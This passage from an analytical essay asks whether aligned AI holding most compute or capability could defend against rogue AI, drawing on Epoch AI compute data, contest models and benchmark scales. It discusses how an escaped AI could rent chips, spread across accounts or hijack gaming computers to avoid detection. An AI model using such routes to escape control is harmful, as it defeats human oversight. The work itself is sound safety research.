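That calculation treats attacks as evenly spread, but an intelligent attacker can choose where to strike. A defender with 99 times the attacker's resources who splits them equally among 100 positions has slightly less at each one than the attacker can bring to any one of them. The defender can do better by being unpredictable. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) models a contest in which the side that commits more to a position wins it. Each side can vary its total spending at random, as long as the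 average stays within its budget. The attacker, which needs to win only one position, does best by picking one at random and putting everything there, while the defender draws a random amount and commits that amount to every position.

If the defender has a budget of X, the attacker has Y and there are n positions, the chance that all of them hold is

1 − nY / (2X) if X is at least nY

X / (2nY) if X is less than nY

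Protecting n positions is therefore like protecting one against an attacker with n times the budget. The results for a defender with 99% of the resources, and the share that would give it a 95% chance, are:

| Positions that must all hold | Chance that they do, with a 99% share | Share needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 99.99% |

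The result is completely different if a defender who loses one position loses nothing else. In the version of the model where each side tries to win as many positions as it can, a defender with 99% of the resources can expect to keep 99.5% of the positions, whether there are ten or a thousand. Whether 99% is enough therefore depends on what happens after a single break-in. An intruder who gets into a small company's accounts harms that company, but may also reach a power grid if the company signs the grid's software updates.

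The formula assumes that an attacker risks only the resources it commits to a position and that every position is equally exposed. In practice, some positions are much easier to defend than others, and a failed attack can reveal the attacker. But the defender's disadvantage doesn't depend on the attacker being cleverer, and increasing the amount of aligned AI won't remove it if the number of positions that must be held grows just as fast.

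### Defences that mix the rules

Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that an intruder into a computer network may have to get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program and send data out without triggering a system that looks for unusual behaviour. A mistake at any of these stages could end the attack, so the saying that an attacker has to succeed only once leaves out much of how people defend networks. Defence within one position can therefore work by best shot, because only one barrier has to succeed.

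Layers like these can offset the risk of having many positions to defend. Suppose there are 100 positions and each barrier misses one attack in 20. The chance that all the positions hold is 0.6% with one barrier at each, 78% with two and 98.8% with three. These figures assume that the barriers fail independently, and barriers that run on copies of the same AI model may not. A single flaw can also get an attacker past every barrier. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, which let attackers read other people's private information on web servers that were designed for outsiders to use.

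Lohn expects that AI may let defenders set up and monitor more layers of defence, but that it may also let attackers make many more attempts. If the number of attacks rises tenfold, defenders have to cut the success rate to a tenth of what it was to keep the number of break-ins the same. But each extra attempt also gives defenders another chance to discover the attacker and trace the attack to its source.

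Spare routes have a similar effect to extra barriers. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who must keep a message or a delivery moving through a network. Every point along a route has to hold, but only one route has to stay open, so the attacker has to block them all. The defence is therefore the best shot among several weakest links. A hospital with its own generator can keep treating patients for a while without the power grid, so the grid is not a position that must hold during that time.

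Other rules fall between these extremes. In a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) suggested ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. With efforts of 1, 3 and 9 and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the result is 4.75, compared with 13 under total effort and 1 under weakest link. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) studied what he called "weaker link" and "better shot" situations, which have Hirshleifer's weakest link and best shot as their extreme cases. A defence against AI might well follow one of these intermediate rules, under which strong defenders can partly make up for weak ones.

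The rule can change during a single defence. When defenders search a widely used program for flaws, more searchers can cover more of the code, so their efforts roughly add up. Once somebody finds a flaw, only one good repair is needed, so how soon it exists depends on the strongest defender. But the repair protects only the machines that install it, and one unrepaired machine may be enough to let an attacker into a whole network. Lohn notes that defenders already share what they learn quickly, often automatically, which helps with installing repairs. Hardware flaws are harder to repair, so a discovery by the strongest AI may protect very few machines.

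## What does a share of compute measure?

Compute share is a sensible measure of the aligned side's strength when defenders' efforts add up, but a phrase like "Anthropic's compute" could mean the chips Anthropic owns, the chips it rents, or all the chips that run its models. Another company may be able to switch off most of those chips.

One company can own chips that another uses, as at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Amazon owns the chips and could cut their power, but Anthropic rents them (probably all of them) for its Claude models.

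The roles are different when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. The models are still OpenAI's, but Microsoft owns and operates the chips they run on, so OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to other work. OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue since April 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how many AI chips exist and who has them, thinks its total for OpenAI probably leaves these chips out. Including them could raise the total by up to about 25%.

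The balance-of-power argument depends on whose model runs on each chip, because a model can be rogue regardless of who pays to run it. The public data are much better on who owns chips and who rents them. Chip makers publish their revenue and reporters find out what developers spend on cloud computing, but companies seldom disclose which models a particular chip runs.

### Owners and users

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

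These shares are a poor guide to which AI the chips run, because all five owners except Meta rent chips out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of five leading developers had available in December 2025, whether rented or supplied by a parent company. The last two columns below, calculated from its median estimates, give each developer's share of the roughly 16 million H100e then operating worldwide and of the five developers' combined 6.13 million.

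| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of world | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% | 10% |

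The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between these laboratories and everything else. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, or only a little over half as much.

The world total is uncertain too. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but customers need time to install what they buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. It concluded in May that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September estimates in the table add up to 31% of the 20 million sold, 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

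Even if all five developers aligned every model perfectly, their models would run on only about 38% of the world's AI chips, so anyone who wants 90% of AI compute to be aligned would still fall far short. Most of the other chips are used for something other than rogue AI. Some run models from smaller developers, or open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others are used to generate images, study proteins or run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its chips about equally between recommender systems and frontier AI. A recommender system can't trace an intruder, but Meta could use the same chips to run a model that can, if it were willing to lose the advertising revenue.

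Leaving those other chips out makes a 90% share possible, but barely. If SpaceXAI's models were rogue and everyone else's were aligned, the aligned share of the five developers' compute would be about 90%. If OpenAI's were the rogue ones, it would be 72%. Requiring more than 90% would therefore mean requiring every developer's models to be aligned. The share changes in even coarser steps than with Kokotajlo's ten minds, because there are five developers and they differ in size.

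A developer's share can also change without anyone building anything. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. If nothing else in the table changed, Anthropic's share of the five developers' compute would rise from 19% to 24% and SpaceXAI's would fall from 10% to 5%, although SpaceXAI would still own the same number of chips.

The December figures are also getting old. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped another 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, equal to an eighth of all the AI compute operating nine months earlier. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on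 cloud computing in all of 2025. It is hard to say how many chips that buys. If all of it went on rent, $40 billion would pay for 2.3 million H100e for a year at $2 an hour each, or 1.1 million at $4.

The gap between the five developers and the rest of the world may close. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive example in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute, their compute grows a third faster than the total, and they have about 80% after five years. A balance of power measured in compute would then depend almost entirely on whether those two companies had aligned their models.

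### From chips to workers

Chips contribute to a defence only by running AI, so the next step is to convert them into copies at work:

copies = (compute given to inference × utilisation) / compute one copy needs

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is often low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

The number of copies in Karnofsky's scenario came from an estimate of this kind. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he used a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earned any money to buy more chips. *Counting AGIs* quotes similar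 forecasts, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AI reaches human level.

These were estimates for models that didn't exist yet. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried the same exercise with GPT-5. It first estimated, from OpenAI's chips and from the number of messages people were sending, that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then needed to know how many tokens make up a day of human work, and tried two answers:

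- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers.
- On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day is then 0.8–8 million tokens, which gives 2.4–24 million workers.

Combining the two produced a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. All these numbers describe workers on tasks that AI can already do, so 7 million copies of GPT-5 wouldn't help find an intruder if GPT-5 couldn't do that task at all.

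The same method can be applied to the December 2025 figures. The last three inputs in this table are assumptions, chosen from within the ranges that Epoch AI used:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million H100e | Estimate for December 2025 |
| Part given to inference | 50% | Reported split for 2025, roughly even |
| Peak speed of one H100e | 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second | Nvidia's specification |
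| Utilisation | 10% | Assumed, from a range of 5–30% |
| Operations per token | 3 × 10^11 | Assumed, from a range of 1–6 × 10^11 |
| Tokens in a day's work | 2.5 million | Assumed, from a range of 0.8–8 million |

The chips used for inference perform about 1.7 × 10^20 useful operations a second, enough for 570 million tokens a second or 50 trillion a day. At 2.5 million tokens per worker per day, that equals about 20 million workers, or 23 for each H100e used for inference. This total is nearly three times the 2025 estimate, partly because OpenAI had almost twice as much compute for inference by December and partly because of the values assumed here. The estimate falls to 1.5 million workers with the most pessimistic values in all three ranges and rises to 560 million with the most optimistic.

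So the conversion is very uncertain even when the number of chips is known fairly well. Much of that uncertainty cancels if both sides run similar models on similar chips, because the same factors raise or lower both sides' worker counts. But the two sides may use their chips differently. Suppose aligned AI has 90% of the compute and rogue AI has 10%. If the aligned developers use half of their chips for research and the rogue side uses all of its chips to run copies, the inference compute splits 45 to 10, and the aligned side has 82% of the workers. If the rogue model also needs only a third as much compute per worker, the workers split 45 to 30, and the aligned share falls to 60%.

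In an emergency, the aligned developers could stop their research and put every chip on inference. OpenAI would then have about 40 million workers instead of 20 million, though most of the first 20 million would already be busy with customers. Anthropic would gain proportionally more, since most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

Two sides with equal compute shares could also run quite different numbers of agents if they have different types of chip. The H100e unit measures a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations, but an agent working on a long task often depends more on memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Newer hardware can therefore run more agents per H100e.

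A newer estimate, from an October 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is based on memory instead of operations. It finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. These figures can't be compared directly with 7 million or 20 million workers at one company, because they cover the whole world and count agents running at the same moment. An agent running day and night also works the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts. The gap between millions and billions again shows how much the number of agents depends on the model.

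### What a rogue population could obtain

An AI that escaped from its developer would need its own source of chips. It could rent them with money it had earned or stolen, hide on other people's machines, or have human allies buy chips for it.

Renting is the easiest to put numbers on. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100e-hour in 2024. At an assumed $2, one H100e costs $17,520 a year. If the rogue population used all its chips to run copies and got 23 workers from each H100e, as in the OpenAI example, it could afford the following:

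| Yearly spending on chips | H100e | Share of 16 million | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5,700 | 0.04% | 130,000 |
| $1 billion | 57,000 | 0.36% | 1.3 million |
| $2.8 billion | 160,000 | 1% | 3.6 million |

The workforce in the first row would be alarming if its members were skilled hackers, but its share of the world's compute is tiny. To reach the 1% that Christiano's example gives to rogue AI, it would have to spend about two-fifths as much as Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025. It would then have to keep expanding to hold that share. If the world's stock of compute tripled the next year and the rogue population rented nothing more, its share would fall to a third of a percent.

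Cloud companies can also check who their customers are, which strengthens Richard Ngo's argument that escaped AI would struggle to keep up with the leading laboratories. Escaped AI might still be difficult to eliminate entirely, because a few thousand H100e spread across many accounts in different countries would be much harder to find than a data centre.

Official totals can miss large numbers of smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. Even if all were H100s, 100,000 chips would be only 0.6% of the 16 million H100e, but that is more than the rogue population in the table could rent for $1 billion. The smugglers were people with buyers, warehouses and time, so their success doesn't show that an AI could do the same.

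Epoch AI also leaves some hardware out of the totals on purpose. It counts flagship AI chips but not Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars or its gaming chips, which some people use for AI. It excludes inventory that it believes chip makers haven't sold yet. If rogue copies ran on a network of hijacked gaming computers, those computers would be counted in neither the rogue side's compute nor the world total.

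All of this concerns escaped AI. A rogue model that its developer still trusts could have far more compute. Each of the five developers had between 4% and 11% of the world's operating AI compute in December 2025, roughly 10 to 30 times what an escaped population could rent for $1 billion. No one could tell from data on owners and users that such a model was rogue.

### Why count compute anyway

Compute can at least be counted, because a handful of companies make nearly all the important chips and report their sales in public accounts. Large data centres also use so much electricity that their power capacity provides a second way to check. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity implies 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the 1.64 million implied by its reported cloud spending.

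The checks don't always work this well. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. OpenAI also had an interest in how investors saw its competitor. Still, an error of this size is small compared with the several-hundredfold range in the number of workers those chips could run.

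Compute also limits what a rogue population can do, however clever its plan. With the most optimistic values from the earlier ranges, one H100e can run about 640 workers on a model like GPT-5, so a population with 5,700 H100e could run at most about 3.7 million. Defenders who knew how many chips it had could be confident of that limit without knowing its aims.

The ceiling rises as developers make models that need less computing power to run. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Part of that fall may come from cheaper chips or thinner profit margins, but if even a third of it came from more efficient models, the same 5,700 H100e could run about four times as many equally capable workers a year later.

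## How can capability be expressed as a share?

The number of chips limits how many copies of a model either side can run, but a defence also depends on how good each copy is. Capability share takes that into account. If two systems have capabilities x and y, the first one's share is

x / (x + y)

Expressing capability as a share only makes sense if zero on the scale means having none of the capability and a score of 20 means having twice as much of it as a score of 10. Weight meets both conditions, so a suitcase makes up the same share of a car's luggage in pounds as in kilograms. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit doesn't. If one day is 10°C (50°F) and the next is 20°C (68°F), the cooler day has a third of the total in Celsius but 42% in Fahrenheit, and neither figure describes the weather because the share depends on the unit.

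Most capability scores are hard to express as shares because, like temperatures, they don't add up to a meaningful total. Fogelson and colleagues note that people often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, which it can do even if the size of the numbers means very little.

Even with a good scale, calculating aligned AI's share of all capability would require adding up the scores of many systems, which is reasonable only if defence depends on total effort.

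### Success rates and error rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it completes. A score of zero means it completed none, and 80% is twice as many tasks as 40%, so each model's share of the combined successes is well defined. But that share depends on which tasks the designers include. Suppose two models both solve every easy task, while the weaker one solves 10 of 50 hard tasks and the stronger one solves 40. On the hard tasks alone, the weaker model has 20% of the two models' combined successes. If the benchmark also has 50 easy tasks, its share is 40%, and with 950 easy tasks it is 49%.

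The problem gets worse as models approach a perfect score. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they can hardly tell the best models apart. Yet small differences near 100% can matter a great deal. Take two models that succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time. One can describe their reliability by the success rate, by the number of nines (log10(1/ε), where ε is the error rate) or by the inverse error rate, 1/ε:

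| Scale | Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 99.9% | 49.8% |
| Nines of reliability | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Inverse error rate | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

The right row depends on the consequences of failure. If a person checks every result and can easily redo the bad ones, the two models are almost interchangeable. If the model watches a network and each error lets an intruder in, the weaker one admits ten times as many intruders, so 9% is the better description. Counting nines suits someone who values every tenfold cut in errors equally.

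The difference is even larger on long jobs. If a job has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, the weaker model finishes it 37% of the time and the stronger one 90%, so the weaker model has 29% of their combined success rate. With 1,000 steps, the rates are 0.004% and 37%, and the weaker model's share falls to about 0.01%.

None of these figures matches the two models' shares of training compute either. Fogelson and colleagues calculate, from a standard relationship between compute and errors, that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, cutting it to a tenth would take about 3 million times as much. Developers can also reduce errors in other ways, such as better training methods, so the real difference in hardware could be far smaller. But a small gain in success rate can still require vastly more compute.

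### Index points and game ratings

Because single benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI lists 41 benchmarks in the index. In the statistical model behind it, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known results. The prediction depends on c and d only through the difference between them, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every c and d while halving every s also gives the same predictions.

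Epoch AI fixed the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In its May 2026 data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, which would give Kimi 49% of their combined score. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0 and GPT-5 to 20 instead, the scores would be 21.6 and 28.2, and Kimi's share would be 43%. If the zero were set at Kimi's own level, its share would be 0%. A share of ECI is therefore meaningless, because it changes with the choice of zero even when the models stay the same.

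Differences in ECI are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the index measures general capability, so a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch AI's separate Cyber ECI is more relevant to defence against hacking, since it includes many cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

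Elo ratings, used in chess, also have an arbitrary zero. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, whether the players are rated 1,200 and 1,600 or 2,200 and 2,600. The lower-rated player's share of the combined rating points would be 43% in the first pair and 46% in the second, but in a game without draws that player's chance of winning would be 1 in 11 in both pairs.

Bradley-Terry strength carries the same information without this fault. It gives each player a positive number γ, and player i beats player j with probability

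γi / (γi + γj)

Fogelson and colleagues credit the philosopher Toby Ord with an interpretation in which each player holds γ lottery tickets and one random draw decides the game. A player with 1 ticket against an opponent's 10 holds 9% of the tickets and so has a 9% chance of winning. An Elo rating is γ on a logarithmic scale. The formula is also Tullock's contest success function with m = 1 and tickets in place of resources.

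So Bradley-Terry strength is the only scale here on which a capability share directly gives the odds of a contest. If researchers ran enough trials between attacking and defending AI systems, they could estimate each side's strength and calculate the kind of share the balance-of-power argument needs. But that share would apply only to contests like those trials, and it wouldn't work where the results go in a circle, as in Carlsmith's example.

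### Time horizons

METR measures capability in human working time. Its staff estimate how long an expert takes on each of many tasks, mostly in software, and record which ones a model completes. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

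Hours have a true zero, and 12 hours is twice 6, so a share of time horizon makes sense. It also fits the example of the two reliable models. If a task consists of independent steps that each fail with probability ε, the longest task that a model completes with probability q has

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε)

steps, or roughly −log(q)/ε. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, while one that succeeds at 99.9% has a horizon of about 690, so the weaker model's share is again 9%. For real models, the share may change with the success rate one asks for, because their curves can have different slopes.

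The larger difficulty is measurement. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. That gives GPT-5.2 33% of the two models' combined hours. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5.2's figure is held at 6 hours, its share could be from 8% to 55%, so the data don't show which model was ahead.

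The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. As models completed more of the tasks, choices in the analysis also mattered more. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, so a share calculated from any longer horizon would have been unreliable too.

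METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length has been doubling every 3.6 months.

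The update also includes tasks that are more open-ended, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. If the score is the number of useful designs, every model scores zero, and a share can't be calculated because the total is also zero. Tracing an unfamiliar intruder may involve as much judgement as designing a test, so a share based on coding tasks could be a poor guide to defence.

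Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google as evidence that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's benchmark, and that the difference is growing. This wouldn't affect shares if every model's horizon shrank by the same factor. But Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Open-weight models' share of real-world capability may therefore be lower than benchmarks suggest.

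### Does the gap close?

The choice of scale also affects how a weaker developer's position changes over time. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, which spends more on training every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. The fixed budget still buys more each year because chips get cheaper and training methods improve for everyone. In the paper's illustration, hardware improves an estimated 1.36-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, which together raise the fixed-budget developer's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) 3.8-fold a year. The frontier developer also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows 11.4-fold.

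If both start from the same place, the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed (log(3.8)/log(11.4)). It takes ten years to get as far as the frontier developer gets in five and a half.

The paper's theorems concern what happens to the gap between them in the long run. Let P(C) be the performance that effective compute C produces, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as C rises. The fixed-budget developer converges with the frontier if, for all growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting amount C0,

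P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t → ∞

This always happens if P has an upper limit, because both developers' scores rise towards that limit and the gap between them shrinks to zero. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, and neither can win rates against a fixed opponent. For example, a cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer's win rate against human players is almost the same as the phone's.

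If P is unbounded, the result depends on how fast it grows. The theorem requires that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls. The developers then converge if and only if P grows more slowly than log log C:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

That is very slow. When C rises from 10^25 to 10^50, log log C (with natural logarithms) rises only from about 4.1 to 4.7. The dividing line falls there because log C grows steadily for both developers but at different rates, so the gap in log C keeps widening. Taking another logarithm turns the ratio of those rates into a constant difference, log(log b / log a), which is about 0.6 for the paper's growth rates. A metric that grows like log log C therefore leaves a fixed gap, and the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than that. The same conclusions hold if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

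Nines of reliability, Bradley-Terry strength and time horizon all seem to grow much faster than log log C, so on those scales the frontier developer keeps its lead. But the theorems are about differences, and a share can behave differently. With the paper's growth rates, the long-run results for one fixed-budget developer against one frontier developer are:

| Metric | Growth with effective compute | Gap | Fixed-budget developer's share |
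|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on fixed tasks | Levels off | Closes | 50% |
| Nines of reliability | In proportion to log C | Keeps widening | 35% |
| Time horizon or Bradley-Terry strength | As a power of C | Keeps widening | Falls towards 0% |

An ever-widening gap is therefore compatible with a steady share of 35%.

Even where convergence is certain, it can take a long time, and the gap usually widens first. The paper's illustration starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and assumes that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months. By its formulas, the gap in success rates on tasks that take people four hours is widest around the start of 2028, when the frontier developer succeeds 85% of the time and the other developer 38%. The gap falls below 5 percentage points only in 2034. By then the frontier developer's time horizon is about 340 times as long as the other developer's, whose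 share measured by time horizon is therefore 0.3%. These dates are illustrative and would be earlier at the recent, faster doubling rate.

The theorems also don't cover rewards that depend on rank. If a contract always goes to the best model, the frontier developer wins it even when its lead is tiny, so the other developer gains nothing as their performance converges. If luck affects who comes first, one can calculate the expected reward from win rates. The redundancy model is also winner-takes-all in the case where only the strongest defender counts.

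Other dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of skill. Once a model can reliably reproduce a software flaw, much of the harm is possible, and further improvement adds less. A developer with a fixed budget will eventually reach such a level, however far ahead the frontier is by then.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are a real example of developers trailing the frontier. They matter to a balance of power because anyone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards and run copies that the developer can't monitor.

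In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7–11 points. In October 2025, it had put the average at three months and about 7 points. Four months is a low estimate, because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model unless the earlier one is significantly better. If the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher to count as catching up, the lag is six months. Closed developers also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, which would make the true gap wider.

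The lag on cybersecurity tasks may be longer. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4–7 months in July 2026, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind and they lack active defenders.

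CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October 2026, Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places 6–7 months behind the frontier on the Cyber ECI. The Cyber ECI uses different tests from AISI's, so this doesn't show that the lag grew after July.

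None of these lags is a share. A lag is the time that has passed since the frontier was at the open model's level, so it depends on how fast the frontier moved. If both stopped improving tomorrow, the lag would grow by a day every day while their relative capability stayed the same. To convert a lag of L months into a share, one needs a scale with meaningful ratios and the number of months, d, in which the frontier doubles on it:

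share = 1 / (1 + 2^(L/d))

Measured by METR's time horizon, the open model has a 40% share if it lags the frontier by four months and the frontier doubles every seven months. Its share is 32% if the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, and 21% if the lag is also seven months.

The ECI gap gives another estimate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a threefold difference in time horizon, which gives the open model a 25% share, or 18–27% across the interval. That is close to the 26% implied by a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time. Both figures compare one open model with one closed model, and both would be too high if open models' horizons have fallen further behind than their ECI scores imply.

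The lag in months is useful in itself to defenders because it is the time they have to prepare before a capability spreads without safeguards. In some cases that time has already passed. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

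## Can many weaker systems stop a stronger one?

A defender who can't get the best model could run many copies of a weaker one. If enough copies could do the better model's work, compute share would be a fair substitute for capability share, and the aligned side could rely on having most of the chips. The evidence supports this for tasks that the weaker model sometimes completes and whose results are easy to check. On long tasks where the weaker model keeps getting stuck, extra copies may add almost nothing.

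### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of completing a task each time it tries. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 1% chance, it takes about 300 attempts to reach 95%. More attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success.

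Copies of one model are often not independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Take a model that completes 30% of a large set of tasks. If it has a 30% chance at every task, ten attempts at each will raise its score to 97%. If it always completes three-tenths of the tasks and never completes the others, its score will stay at 30%. Real results usually fall in between. Fogelson and colleagues give a formula that often fits the benchmark scores of models that try repeatedly and can check their answers:

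log(success rate with k attempts) = a × k^b

Both a and b are negative. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time and b is −0.5 (an assumed value), at least one of ten attempts succeeds 68% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds 89% of the time. The gains shrink because the tasks still unsolved are the ones the model is least likely to solve.

Someone also has to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. Engineers who repair a software flaw can rerun the attack to see whether it still works. But if 40 copies of a model each name a different employee's account as the one an intruder is using, the defender may have no way to pick the right answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the value of such checks by letting models submit answers repeatedly. They ran every model both ways, telling it either whether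 each answer was correct or only that its answer had been saved. Knowing whether answers were correct helped most on a set of expert academic questions and a set of software engineering tasks.

When defenders have no way to check an answer, they can let the copies vote on it. If each copy is right 60% of the time and the copies err independently, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy if each copy is right less than half the time. With copies that are right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 2% of the time.

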